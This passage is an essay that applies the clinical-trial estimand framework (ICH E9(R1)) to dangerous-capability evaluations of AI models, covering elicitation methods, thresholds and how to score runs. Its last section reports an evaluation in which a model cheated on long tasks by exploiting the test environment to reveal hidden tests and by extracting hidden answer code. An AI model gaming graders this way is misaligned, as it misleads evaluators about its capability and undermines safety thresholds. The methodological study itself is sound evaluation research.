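# What a dangerous-capability evaluation estimates: the ICH E9(R1) estimand framework applied to capability elicitation

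## What an estimand is, and why drug trials must state one

An estimand is the precisely defined quantity that a study aims to estimate. The term comes from statistics and came into regular use in drug regulation on 20 November 2019, when regulators adopted ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline usually called E9(R1). ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical requirements. Under E9(R1), a company that tests a medicine should specify in advance which effect the trial will measure, including how the measurement will account for patients who stop taking the drug, add another one or die.

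People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face a similar problem, because a model's score depends heavily on how they run it. ICH wrote E9(R1) for studies of medical treatments, mainly randomised trials but also trials without a comparison group and observational studies. Applying it to AI evaluation is an argument by analogy, so this section explains the clinical framework first.

### One trial, two correct answers

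*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of STEP 1, a trial of a weekly injection for weight loss. The trial randomly assigned 1,961 adults who had obesity, or who were overweight and had at least one related condition, to semaglutide or a placebo, two to one, for 68 weeks. Both groups also received a lifestyle intervention. The semaglutide group lost 14.9% of its body weight on average and the placebo group 2.4%. *Efficacy and Safety of Once-Weekly Subcutaneous Semaglutide 2.4 MG in Adults* (2021), a meeting abstract by the same team on the same trial, reported those figures and a second pair, 16.9% for semaglutide and 2.4% for placebo.

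Both pairs are right. The 14.9% is the average over everyone in the semaglutide group, whether or not they kept taking the drug or turned to another treatment (a "rescue intervention"). The 16.9% is an estimate of what that average would have been if everyone had stayed on the drug and nobody had used a rescue intervention. By week 68, about 26% of the semaglutide group and 31% of the placebo group had stopped treatment at least once, according to *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data*, a later reanalysis of the trial. People who stop taking an effective weight-loss drug usually regain weight, so including them lowers the average weight loss. Stopping a placebo should make little difference, and the placebo figure is the same in both pairs.

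Measured against placebo, the drug's effect was 12.4 percentage points on the one reading (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 13.4) and 14.4 on the other (13.6 to 15.3). The intervals do not overlap, which might tempt a reader to ask whether the gap is statistically significant. Wharton, Astrup and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and reporting treatment effects in clinical trials for weight management*, advise against such tests, since the two estimates mean different things. (Some of that team work for Novo Nordisk, which funded STEP 1.)

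Two points of body weight is a modest discrepancy, and Wilding and colleagues describe the results as similar, but the discrepancy can be proportionally larger. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial that compared weekly with daily insulin on glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar. The difference between the regimens was 0.18 percentage points assuming everyone kept to their regimen and took nothing else, and 0.09 points regardless of what they took. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but someone choosing between the regimens would still want to know which figure they were reading.

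### What intention to treat leaves out

Trial statisticians had a standard answer to this problem long before 2019, the intention-to-treat principle, which ICH set out in the original E9 guideline of 1998. Under this principle, investigators follow all patients to the end of the trial, and analysts compare them by the treatment they were assigned, whatever they went on to take. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured, so a later difference must come from the assignment or from chance. An analyst who drops some patients afterwards loses that guarantee.

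Ratitch, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials*, point out that the intention-to-treat principle covers both which patients to include and which data to include on each patient, and that the original emphasis was mostly on the patients. An analyst who includes every patient and every measurement estimates the effect of *being assigned* to a drug, which can differ from the effect of *taking* it. Ratitch and colleagues argue that payers, who bear the cost of a prescription whether or not the patient finishes it, may well want the effect of assignment. A doctor telling one patient what to expect generally wants the effect of the drug taken as prescribed. E9(R1) similarly says that randomisation remains a cornerstone, but that the intention-to-treat effect is not always the most relevant to the decision.

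Analysing only the people who completed their treatment does not solve the problem, as Wharton and colleagues show using the SCALE trials of liraglutide, an older weight-loss drug. Patients who quit liraglutide typically did so because they could not tolerate it, while patients who quit the placebo typically did so because it was not working. The completers are therefore people who could tolerate the drug in one group and people who were content with their progress in the other. Randomisation made the original groups comparable, but these two groups of completers are not.

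The push for a better vocabulary began with missing data. In a 2010 report on missing data in clinical trials, the US National Research Council urged investigators to define the estimand first and then choose an analysis to fit it. ICH released a draft of E9(R1) for consultation in August 2017. Ratitch and colleagues thought that practice had still not caught up with the council's advice by 2019, with analysts using their habitual methods and readers having to infer the estimand from the method.

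An ordinary statement of a trial's purpose can leave open which of several effects the trial should estimate. The training slides that accompany the guideline, which are not official guidance, use the example of how a drug for type 2 diabetes changes glycated haemoglobin at week 24 compared with no treatment (ICH, 2021). Some patients will not tolerate the drug, so this could mean the effect regardless of whether patients stay on it, the effect if all of them could stay on it, or the effect among the kind of patient who can. The same three readings exist for patients who need additional medication. Combining the two sets of readings gives nine quantities, each a fair interpretation of the same sentence in a protocol.

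### From objective to estimate

ICH E9(R1) sets out an order for planning a trial. Investigators start from the trial's objective and turn it into a clinical question by defining an estimand. Then they choose an *estimator*, the method they will use to calculate a number, the *estimate*, from the data. Finally, they plan a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they vary the estimator's assumptions while keeping the same estimand, to see whether the conclusion still holds. In a tipping-point analysis, which is one common form, they work out how bad the unrecorded outcomes would have to be to change the result.

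In STEP 1, the objective was to learn whether semaglutide helps people lose weight. The main estimand was the difference in average weight change at week 68, regardless of whether participants stopped treatment or received rescue treatment. The estimator was a statistical model fitted to the recorded weights, and the estimate was 12.4 percentage points. The 14.4 points for full adherence is an estimate of a different estimand, not a sensitivity analysis of the 12.4. Even a large gap between the two would not have been evidence that either was unreliable.

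When investigators don't specify an estimand, their method of analysis determines by default which treatment effect the trial estimates. Cro and colleagues found an example in a trial of baricitinib, a drug for atopic dermatitis. The trial estimated the effect the drug would have if no patient stopped treatment or received rescue therapy. The investigators had set to missing all data recorded after either event, and their model implicitly filled the gaps using data from patients who had continued treatment without rescue. But a reader could easily suppose that the result described the drug's effect in routine use, because the investigators analysed every patient in the group to which they had been randomised. Readers needed statistical training and a close look at the methods to find out which effect the trial had estimated.

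ICH accepts that some estimands are impossible to estimate reliably. In that case, the investigators should choose a different estimand or design and go through the steps again. They should not choose the question to fit the data they happen to collect or the method they prefer. Changing the estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility.

To write an estimand down, investigators specify a short list of attributes. Here they are for the main estimand of STEP 1:

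| Attribute | What it fixes | In STEP 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The conditions under comparison, which may be whole regimens | Weekly semaglutide 2.4 mg or placebo, each with a lifestyle intervention |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | Adults without diabetes who have a body-mass index of at least 30, or at least 27 with a weight-related condition |
| Variable | The outcome for each patient | Percentage change in body weight from the start to week 68 |
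| Handling of remaining intercurrent events | What to do about later events that the other attributes do not already cover | Use the weight at week 68 regardless of stopping or rescue |
| Population-level summary | How to combine the individual outcomes into a comparison | Difference between the group averages |

The word "remaining" matters because the description of the treatment can already cover some events. If the treatment is drug A added to background drug B "dosed as required", a change in the dose of B is part of the treatment. If the treatment is drug A alone, the investigators have to address that change separately.

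### Intercurrent events and missing data

ICH defines an intercurrent event as one that occurs after treatment starts and affects either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements. Stopping the drug or adding another affects interpretation. If two patients have the same blood sugar at week 24 but one has been taking extra medication, their readings give different information about the drug on trial. Death affects whether measurements exist, as does the amputation of a leg in a trial that tracks symptoms of diabetic foot ulcers.

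Such events also happen in ordinary medical practice, where patients stop drugs and add others, so they are not a defect in a trial. ICH warns that the results of a trial designed to suppress them may have little relevance to that practice.

Missing data, unlike intercurrent events, are measurements that would have been meaningful for the estimand but that nobody collected. ICH gives the example of two cancer patients. One switches to another treatment during the trial, which is an intercurrent event, so the investigators must decide how the trial's question should account for the switch. The other has not had the outcome event when the trial ends. That patient will still have an eventual outcome, but the investigators never see it, so they need a statistical method to handle the missing data. A dead patient's blood pressure is not missing data, because there is nothing to collect.

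Whether an absent measurement counts as missing data can depend on the estimand. In PIONEER-1, a diabetes trial discussed in *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*, some patients used rescue medication. Suppose one of them has no later blood-sugar reading. The reading is missing if the investigator wants to estimate the treatment's effect regardless of rescue. If the investigator instead wants the effect in the absence of rescue, the reading is irrelevant because it would also have reflected the rescue drug, and the investigator has to predict a value whether or not the clinic took the reading.

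### The five strategies

In E9(R1), a *strategy* is a way of building an intercurrent event into the question. ICH describes five, and investigators may use different ones for different events in the same trial.

Under the *treatment policy* strategy, investigators use each patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred, for example whether or not the patient took additional medication. This is the intention-to-treat approach, and it produced the 14.9% in STEP 1. It cannot be used when the event is death, because a patient who has died has no later outcome to measure.

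A *hypothetical* strategy concerns a world in which the event does not happen. In many trials, doctors must be free, for ethical reasons, to give additional medication to patients who are doing badly, and the investigators may want to know what the outcomes would have been if it had not been available. ICH insists that they describe the imagined world exactly. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could describe two quite different patients, one who cannot get any and one who is doing too well to need it.

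ICH also doubts that regulators would be interested in how patients who stopped because of an adverse reaction would have done had they continued, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the drug will not help. The 16.9% in STEP 1 comes close to this kind of estimate. Wilding and colleagues call the estimand behind it the "trial product" estimand, which Wharton and colleagues identify with ICH's hypothetical strategy. In the semaglutide group, 59 participants (4.5%, against 0.8% on placebo) stopped because of gastrointestinal events, and the estimate treats them as if they had kept taking the drug despite those events. The figure is useful as a measure of what the drug can do in people who take it, but too high as a forecast for a whole population of patients.

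A *composite variable* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A patient who stops because of toxicity counts as a treatment failure, as does a patient for whom the drug did not work. The analyst then needs no assumptions about what would have happened after the patient stopped. But the resulting score may be hard to interpret, because it treats a death and an abandoned prescription as the same kind of failure.

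The *while on treatment* strategy considers only outcomes before the intercurrent event. For example, a drug for symptom relief in terminally ill patients can be judged by how they felt before they died. Investigators also have to consider how long this period lasts, because a drug that improves symptoms but causes people to stop sooner can look better than it is.

The last of the five, the *principal stratum* strategy, changes the population. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a vaccine makes infections milder among people who would become infected even after vaccination. These people form a principal stratum, defined by what *would* happen to them under a given treatment. ICH warns against confusing the stratum with the patients in whom the event actually occurred, because those patients will often be different kinds of people in the treated group than in the control group.

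Suppose a vaccine trial has 100 people in each arm. In each arm, 10 are frail and will catch the infection with or without the vaccine, with a severity of 8 on a ten-point scale. Another 20 are sturdier and will catch it only without the vaccine, with a severity of 3. Suppose also that the vaccine doesn't change the severity of an infection once someone has it. The average severity among infected patients is then 8 in the vaccine arm, where only the frail are infected, and about 4.7 in the placebo arm, where both groups are. Comparing these averages suggests that the vaccine makes the illness much worse, even though its effect on severity is zero in the principal stratum, the frail people who catch the infection either way.

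Investigators cannot observe who belongs to the stratum. They have to infer whether an infected patient in the placebo arm is frail or sturdy from characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. ICH says that such analyses usually need strong assumptions, and that it may be hard to assess whether those assumptions are correct.

### How well trials comply, and what statisticians still dispute

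ICH calls on investigators to state a primary estimand in the trial protocol, and Wharton and colleagues expected in 2021 that US and European guidelines would require new weight-loss trials to report their results in terms of estimands. Elsewhere, trials were slow to adopt the practice. Cro and colleagues examined 255 randomised trials published in 2020 in six leading medical journals. None clearly stated every attribute of its estimand, though the reviewers could use their statistical expertise to reconstruct it from the reported methods in 117 trials (46%). The missing information was mostly about how trials handled intercurrent events. Such events were reported in 95% of the trials, but the reviewers could determine how they were handled in only about half. In 24 trials, some patients died and the reviewers could tell how the investigators had dealt with the deaths. Of these, 19 had estimated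 the effect as if the patients had not died. It seems unlikely that many of those investigators would have chosen to estimate that effect if they had been asked.

These trials came out within about a year of the guideline's adoption, so the review is better evidence of the problem ICH set out to fix than of any failure to fix it. The same is true of *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2021), which checked 50 protocols from October 2020 and found that none explicitly described the primary estimand. In *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials*, a review of trials whose design can change as results come in, 141 of 146 articles did not state one. Not everyone who sets standards for publication has accepted the idea either. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a proposal to include estimands in the 2025 version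 of CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, did not reach consensus.

People who do use the framework disagree about parts of it. In December 2025, after more than five years of practice, a working group sponsored by the European pharmaceutical industry sent ICH a list of points it wanted clarified (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*). Several concern what counts as an intercurrent event. The definition covers only events after treatment starts, but some cell therapies take time to manufacture, and a patient can withdraw between assignment and the first dose. If a laboratory spoils a blood sample, some statisticians call this an intercurrent event because no measurement exists, while others call it missing data because the patient's blood had a value that the laboratory failed to read. The second view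 seems stronger, given how ICH defines missing data, but the wording leaves room for the first. Users also disagree about whether investigators should list every event that would matter clinically or only those they expect to be common.

A deeper complaint concerns treatment policy, the most widely used strategy. ICH says both that the intercurrent event is irrelevant to the effect of interest and that it is part of the treatments being compared. Fletcher and colleagues object that these cannot both be true, because if rescue medication is part of the treatment, it may help cause the outcome, which would make it relevant to the effect.

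Fletcher and colleagues also report that regulators have sometimes agreed an estimand with a company in advance, asked for a different one after the results were in, and given the later one priority in the decision. This is the companies' account, and the paper gives neither numbers nor the regulators' reasons. If it happens often, it weakens the main intended practical benefit of E9(R1), which is that both sides agree on the estimand before either has seen the results.

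### Capability elicitation and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and score the results. The scores help show whether the model has reached a *threshold*, a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files or limits on who may use it.

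A trained model's performance on such tasks depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and on whether the model can run code, search the web or try again after a failure. Those abilities depend on the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it has in view at each step) and runs it in a loop until it finishes or exhausts its computing budget. Evaluators can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on examples of similar tasks. A *method* is a complete way of running the model, including its prompt, tools, harness, budget and any fine-tuning. *Capability elicitation* is the work of finding methods that bring out the performance an evaluator wants to measure.

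Suppose a developer has 50 hacking tasks and sets its threshold at 25 solved. The model solves 15 with a bare prompt and 28 with a good harness and repeated attempts. Both scores are correct, just as 14.9% and 16.9% are both correct, but only the second is over the threshold. A few months later, somebody may invent a method that gets the same model to 40.

The developer might have wanted a *fixed-set estimand*, the model's performance under methods listed before testing began. If the list held only the bare prompt, the answer is 15. It might instead have wanted a *dated estimand*, performance under the best method known on a stated date. The answer is then 28, provided that nobody knew a better method that day. Or it might have wanted an *any-method estimand*, the highest performance that any method within a stated cost could reach, including methods not yet invented. The 28 is only a lower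 bound on that.

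## How to write the estimand of a capability evaluation

In the hacking example, a developer who says only that it "tested the model's hacking ability" has not said whether it was trying to estimate the 15, the 28 or the 40. It can specify which by filling in the attributes that ICH lists for a trial. No published work appears to have applied them to elicitation, so the translation here is a proposal by analogy, and some readers may want to define a few of the attributes differently.

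### From patients to tasks

| Attribute in a trial | Counterpart in a capability evaluation | In the hacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The method applied to the model | A named harness, with up to ten attempts at each task |
| Population | The tasks that the claim covers | These 50 tasks, or all tasks of the same kind |
| Variable | The score on each task | Solved or not solved |
| Population-level summary | The way of combining the scores | Share of tasks solved |

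The tasks in an evaluation correspond to the patients in a trial, because the evaluator applies a method to each task and averages over the tasks, just as a trial gives a treatment to each patient and averages over the patients. The model is a fixed part of the question, so the evaluator names it once. Fine-tuning changes the model, but it counts as part of the method here because the question is what people can get out of the model the developer built.

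An evaluator has to describe a method as fully as a trial protocol describes a regimen, including the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a protocol that tells patients to take semaglutide but to stop if they have serious side effects. A patient who stops because of such effects has followed the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. Similarly, if a method allows ten attempts, a run that ends after ten failures has followed it, whereas a run that ends after two because the harness crashed has deviated from it.

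Hernán and colleagues think E9(R1) puts the steps in the wrong order, because investigators who follow it list intercurrent events before specifying the treatments that determine which events matter. They count four attributes in the guideline, the ones in the table, and doubt that ICH meant intercurrent events to be a fifth, whereas *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) counts five. Either way, the evaluator has to decide how to handle these events, and fully specifying the method leaves fewer of them to handle.

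The population may be larger than the set of tasks the evaluator has. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark.

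That distinction would matter to the developer with the hacking tasks, whose model solved 28 of 50, or 56%, against a threshold of 50%. On those 50 tasks the model is above the threshold, leaving aside run-to-run variation. If the 50 are a random sample from a larger population of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on that population is roughly 42% to 70%, so the developer cannot be sure whether that rate is above the threshold.

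The variable also needs care when a model's success is partly luck. If a model solves a task in one run out of five, its average score over runs is 0.2, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 0.89. An evaluator can specify the ten attempts in either the variable or the method, as long as one of them includes it. For the summary, most evaluators use a plain average, which can mislead if the harm requires several stages to succeed in a row. For example, a model that always completes four of an attack's five stages scores 80% but never completes the attack.

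### The adaptation by Binette and Reiter

The closest precedent is *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024), which adapts E9(R1) to machine learning in general. Binette and Reiter were worried about *rank reversals*, in which an evaluation ranks the worse of two models first. Their version of an estimand has four components: the scope (the population of cases the evaluation is meant to cover), the strategy for acquiring and handling data, the metric, and the method of aggregation.

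One of Binette and Reiter's examples compares a linear regression with a decision tree for predicting house prices in 20,640 Californian census districts. The tree was far more accurate across the state. They then repeatedly drew 2,000 training examples and estimated each model's error with the standard technique of predicting each example from all the others. The linear model had the lower estimated error about 75% of the time. The samples usually missed a few districts with extreme characteristics, and for some of these the linear model predicted prices in the negative millions.

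Binette and Reiter's language-model example uses a benchmark of formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, and Mistral 7b Instruct on 80% and 45%. They set aside a third category, on which open-source models do very badly. Which model scores higher overall depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. With equal numbers of each, Mistral leads by 62.5% to 62%. If 60% are easy, Llama leads by 67.2% to 66%. The models tie when about 53% of the questions are easy, and someone reading a leaderboard is unlikely to know the actual share. Binette and Reiter propose specifying the scope, for instance as a probability distribution over prompts, or reporting separate scores for narrower scopes and combining them openly.

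Binette and Reiter keep ICH's population, variable and summary, which they call scope, metric and aggregation, but replace treatment with data handling. They define intercurrent events only in a footnote, and the analogous problems they discuss are inconsistent labels, missing labels and unrepresentative samples. ICH would treat most of these as data quality or missing data problems. Binette and Reiter's framework has no category for a model that refuses a task or finds the answer key.

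The elicitation method has no component of its own either. An evaluator could include it by defining the subject of the evaluation as the whole system, including the harness. Or the evaluator could make the prompt part of the scope, as Binette and Reiter do when they suggest scoring a model separately under different prompt templates. They have good reason to suggest this, since they cite findings that models change rank when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Averaging over templates makes sense when choosing a model for ordinary use, because users will word their prompts in many ways. It makes less sense for a misuse threshold, because someone trying to misuse a model will keep using whichever template works.

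One piece of Binette and Reiter's advice would be risky if applied to elicitation. Binette had earlier helped to evaluate a system that identifies inventors in patent records, and the people labelling the data could start from the system's own predictions. The resulting score measured how far the system was from a version of itself with the obvious errors corrected. Binette and Reiter think this quantity should have been stated as the estimand, not mentioned as a possible source of bias. That would have described the score accurately, and the score was still useful for improving the system. But by the same reasoning, a developer that only had time for a bare prompt could name bare-prompt performance as its estimand and report it with no caveat. Defining the question before collecting the data, as in E9(R1), protects against this better.

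Other work accounts for the elicitation method without using the estimand framework. For benchmarks in which a model acts over many steps, Stanford AIMS Lab treats the combination of model and harness as the thing under test, and warns that the measured ability then partly reflects the harness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements of an evaluation in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the method, but splits the method up, with fine-tuning under the system's identity, tools and budget under "operational context", and prompts under inputs. Because its purpose is to describe evaluations, it gives no rule for which combination of model and method a headline score should refer to.

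### Jo and Wilson on theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators infer capability from a benchmark score rather than measure it directly. The inference depends on a theory of what it means to be capable. Most evaluators use the simplest one, *classical test theory*, without stating it. In this theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages to zero, so capability is average success.

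*Item response theory* instead assumes a hidden ability, θ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, equal accuracy does not imply equal ability. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower ability score on the one with easier questions. They conclude that different theories lead to different estimands.

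Jo and Wilson also point out that both theories treat errors as noise, which is a fair approximation for people but a poor one for language models. A model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings used to generate text and the conversation so far. They write the score on a question as a true value, plus a term for each of these influences, plus noise. To recover the true value, they test several phrasings of each question and assume the effects of natural rephrasings average to zero.

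Suppose a model's success rate on a task is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 under three equally natural prompts. For a misuse threshold, 0.7 is more relevant than the average, since anyone can copy a good prompt. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities therefore has to reject Jo and Wilson's assumption that the model's capability is the average, 0.5, and that the differences between prompts are a nuisance. Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card", a checklist, has an entry for which influences the evaluator averaged over and which they held fixed. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson averaged over phrasings and held the inference strategy fixed, with no reasoning and no picking the best of several samples. For elicitation, the card needs a third option for influences that the evaluator *maximised* over.

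Jo and Wilson accept that a vague benchmark score can serve as an engineering tool if it goes up when models improve, but they worry about people reusing such scores for claims about safety. Thresholds are a clear example, because a developer's obligations depend on whether a score is above or below the threshold.

### The three estimands in symbols

Suppose a claim covers n tasks, and write sᵢ(m) for the probability that the model solves task i under method m. The mean success rate under that method is

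V(m) = ( s₁(m) + s₂(m) + … + sₙ(m) ) / n

The three estimands differ in the set of methods over which the evaluator looks for the highest V:

| Estimand | Set of methods | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set | F, the methods listed before testing begins | Maximum of V(m) for m in F |
| Dated | K(t), the methods known at date t | Maximum of V(m) for m in K(t) |
| Any-method | M(B), all methods that cost at most B, invented or not | Supremum of V(m) for m in M(B) |

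The supremum is the smallest number that no method in the set scores above. For a finite set it equals the maximum, but an infinite set may have no best method. If successive prompts score 70%, 75%, 77.5% and so on, approaching 80% without reaching it, there is no maximum and the supremum is 80%. The cost limit B is needed because, with unlimited money, a method could include retraining the model from scratch.

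*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports two figures that come close to estimates of the fixed-set and dated estimands. Both are scores for the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. The model scored about 33% with a simple harness that the researchers used throughout, and 62.2% with the best harness on the public leaderboard. The 33% is a fixed-set estimate with one method on the list, and the 62.2% is roughly a dated one, if "known" means publicly known. The researchers note that the leaderboard harnesses nearly always differ from one data point to the next, so a trend in the higher figure combines progress in models and harnesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem, because it estimates models' general capability from existing benchmark scores, which depend on the prompt, the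 harness and the computing budget.

If every listed method is known by date t, and every known method costs no more than B, then F lies inside K(t), and K(t) lies inside M(B). In that case

max V over F ≤ max V over K(t) ≤ sup V over M(B)

because a larger set still contains the best method from the smaller one. With the bare prompt as the only listed method, the values in the hacking example are 30%, 56% and at least 80%. The order can break if the sets are not nested. Suppose the best known method makes a thousand attempts at each task, and B pays for ten. The dated estimand can then be higher than the any-method one. An evaluator who wants to compare the three should use the same cost limit for all of them, along with the same tasks and scoring.

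If any method in F has a V above the threshold, the maximum over F is also above it, and so are the dated and any-method quantities, which are at least as large. A developer whose listed harness solves 28 tasks doesn't need to look for a better method, because the model already exceeds the threshold of 25 on all three estimands. A model that solves 15 tasks with a bare prompt is under the threshold on the fixed-set estimand, but may still be above it on the other two. To settle those, the developer would need an upper limit on what other methods can achieve, and testing one method gives only a lower limit.

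This reasoning concerns the true V(m), but an evaluator has only estimates, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten methods each solve each of 50 tasks with probability one half. Every V(m) is 50%, but by luck the highest of the ten scores will be about 30 tasks on average, or roughly 60%. The usual remedy is to choose the method on one group of tasks and report its score on held-out tasks, which nobody used for tuning or choosing. Selection does not bias the held-out score upward, and the V it estimates is a lower bound on the maximum.

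### Best method overall, or best method for each task

"Performance under the best method" is still ambiguous, because the evaluator can pick the best method once for the whole task set or separately for each task. Suppose methods A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 30 tasks solved by both. Performance is 60% if the evaluator picks one method for the whole set, but 90% if they pick the better method for each task, since at least one method solves 90 of the tasks. These are different estimands, and only the second would exceed a threshold of 75%. The per-task figure is always at least as high, because picking separately for each task includes the option of picking the same method every time.

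The definitions in the table use the first order, one method for all tasks. They can still account for a determined person who tries A and, if it fails, tries B, because "try A, then B" is itself a method, with a V of 90% and up to twice the resources. The maximum over single methods includes it if it is in the set and within the budget.

Whether it belongs in the set depends on the task. Someone trying to open a locked file knows at once whether A has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure may not know which of two answers to trust, and cannot reach the 90% without the evaluator's answer key. A failed intrusion may also alert the defenders and rule out a second try. In cases like these, an evaluator who reports the per-task figure credits the model with a choice that no real user could make.

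Running A again can also produce some of this gain. If A's successes were pure luck, with a 60% chance on every task, two runs would solve 84% of the tasks at least once. An evaluator should run A a second time before crediting B with the rise from 60% to 90%.

### Where the analogy with trials fails

E9(R1) defines an estimand as a comparison between the outcomes of the same patients under different treatments. A capability evaluation often has no second arm, because the developer wants to know whether V is above a fixed threshold of 50%. The guideline also covers trials without a comparison group, and its US edition, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), calls for an alternative treatment only "as appropriate". The definition better fits studies in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it, which Carro and colleagues classify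 separately as *impact evaluations*.

An evaluator can also observe outcomes that a trial statistician has to infer. Nobody can take both semaglutide and a placebo for the same 68 weeks, so a trial has to compare groups of patients. But an evaluator can run a model on a task under method A, restore the starting state, and run it on the same task under method B. The evaluator can even see the counterpart of a principal stratum, because the tasks that the model solves under both methods are the 30 on both lists, though luck in each run can affect which tasks are listed.

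The evaluator has to restore the state properly. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and the websites the model consults may change between runs. An engineer who has watched the model fail a task under A may also design B to suit that task.

Trials also estimate the average effect of treatments that investigators chose in advance, whereas a capability evaluator averages over tasks and then takes the maximum over methods. Enrolling more patients narrows the confidence interval around the same effect, but trying more methods can raise the estimate itself, so the result depends on the evaluators' skill and budget. Suppose two competent teams test the same model on the same tasks, and one reports 56% and the other 80%. Each may be right about the best method it tried. But if both claim to have estimated the any-method estimand with the same B, the first team's estimate is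 at least 24 points too low, and a confidence interval calculated from its own runs would not reveal the error.

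## Cheating, refusals and exhausted budgets as intercurrent events

Even when an evaluator completely specifies the method, tasks and scoring, events during the run can make the score hard to interpret. The model may find the answer key, refuse the task or use up its computing budget halfway through. These are intercurrent events in ICH's sense. None of the evaluators discussed below uses the term, but they all have to decide how to handle such events. In a 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model, that decision changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

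### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, including whether they could automate AI research. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR had set out to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

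METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR finds the human times for most of the tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. METR runs the model six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It then fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of success against the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

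The version of the task suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The horizon estimate for a strong model therefore depends on a few long tasks, and METR detected cheating in every one of Sol's attempts at several of them.

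METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

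| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

For scale, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of it. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says that their review did not change its conclusions.)

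The 11.3 hours comes from a composite variable strategy, in which METR makes cheating part of the outcome by counting any attempt that breaks the rules as a failure. The figure therefore depends on the model's tendency to cheat as well as its skill. A model that could solve a task within the rules but takes a shortcut gets no credit for it, so two equally skilled models can have different horizons. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so an evaluator could change the figure by rewriting the instructions.

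Counting attempts that cheated as successes roughly corresponds to treatment policy, under which an evaluator uses the automatic grader's score however the model obtained it. Under a strict treatment policy, though, an attempt that cheated and still failed would remain a failure. The question is then how long a task the model can get the grader to accept. That matters little to someone worried about automated AI research, because a model that reads the expected answer has not done any research.

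### Why discarding the attempts does not help

Discarding the cheating attempts can remove whole tasks from the estimate. Suppose a suite has four long tasks, and a model attempts each of them six times. On each of two tasks, it never cheats and succeeds in three attempts. On the other two, it cheats every time. Its success rate is 25% (6 out of 24) if cheating counts as failure, and 75% (18 out of 24) if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 50% (6 out of 12), but it describes only the two tasks on which the model never cheated.

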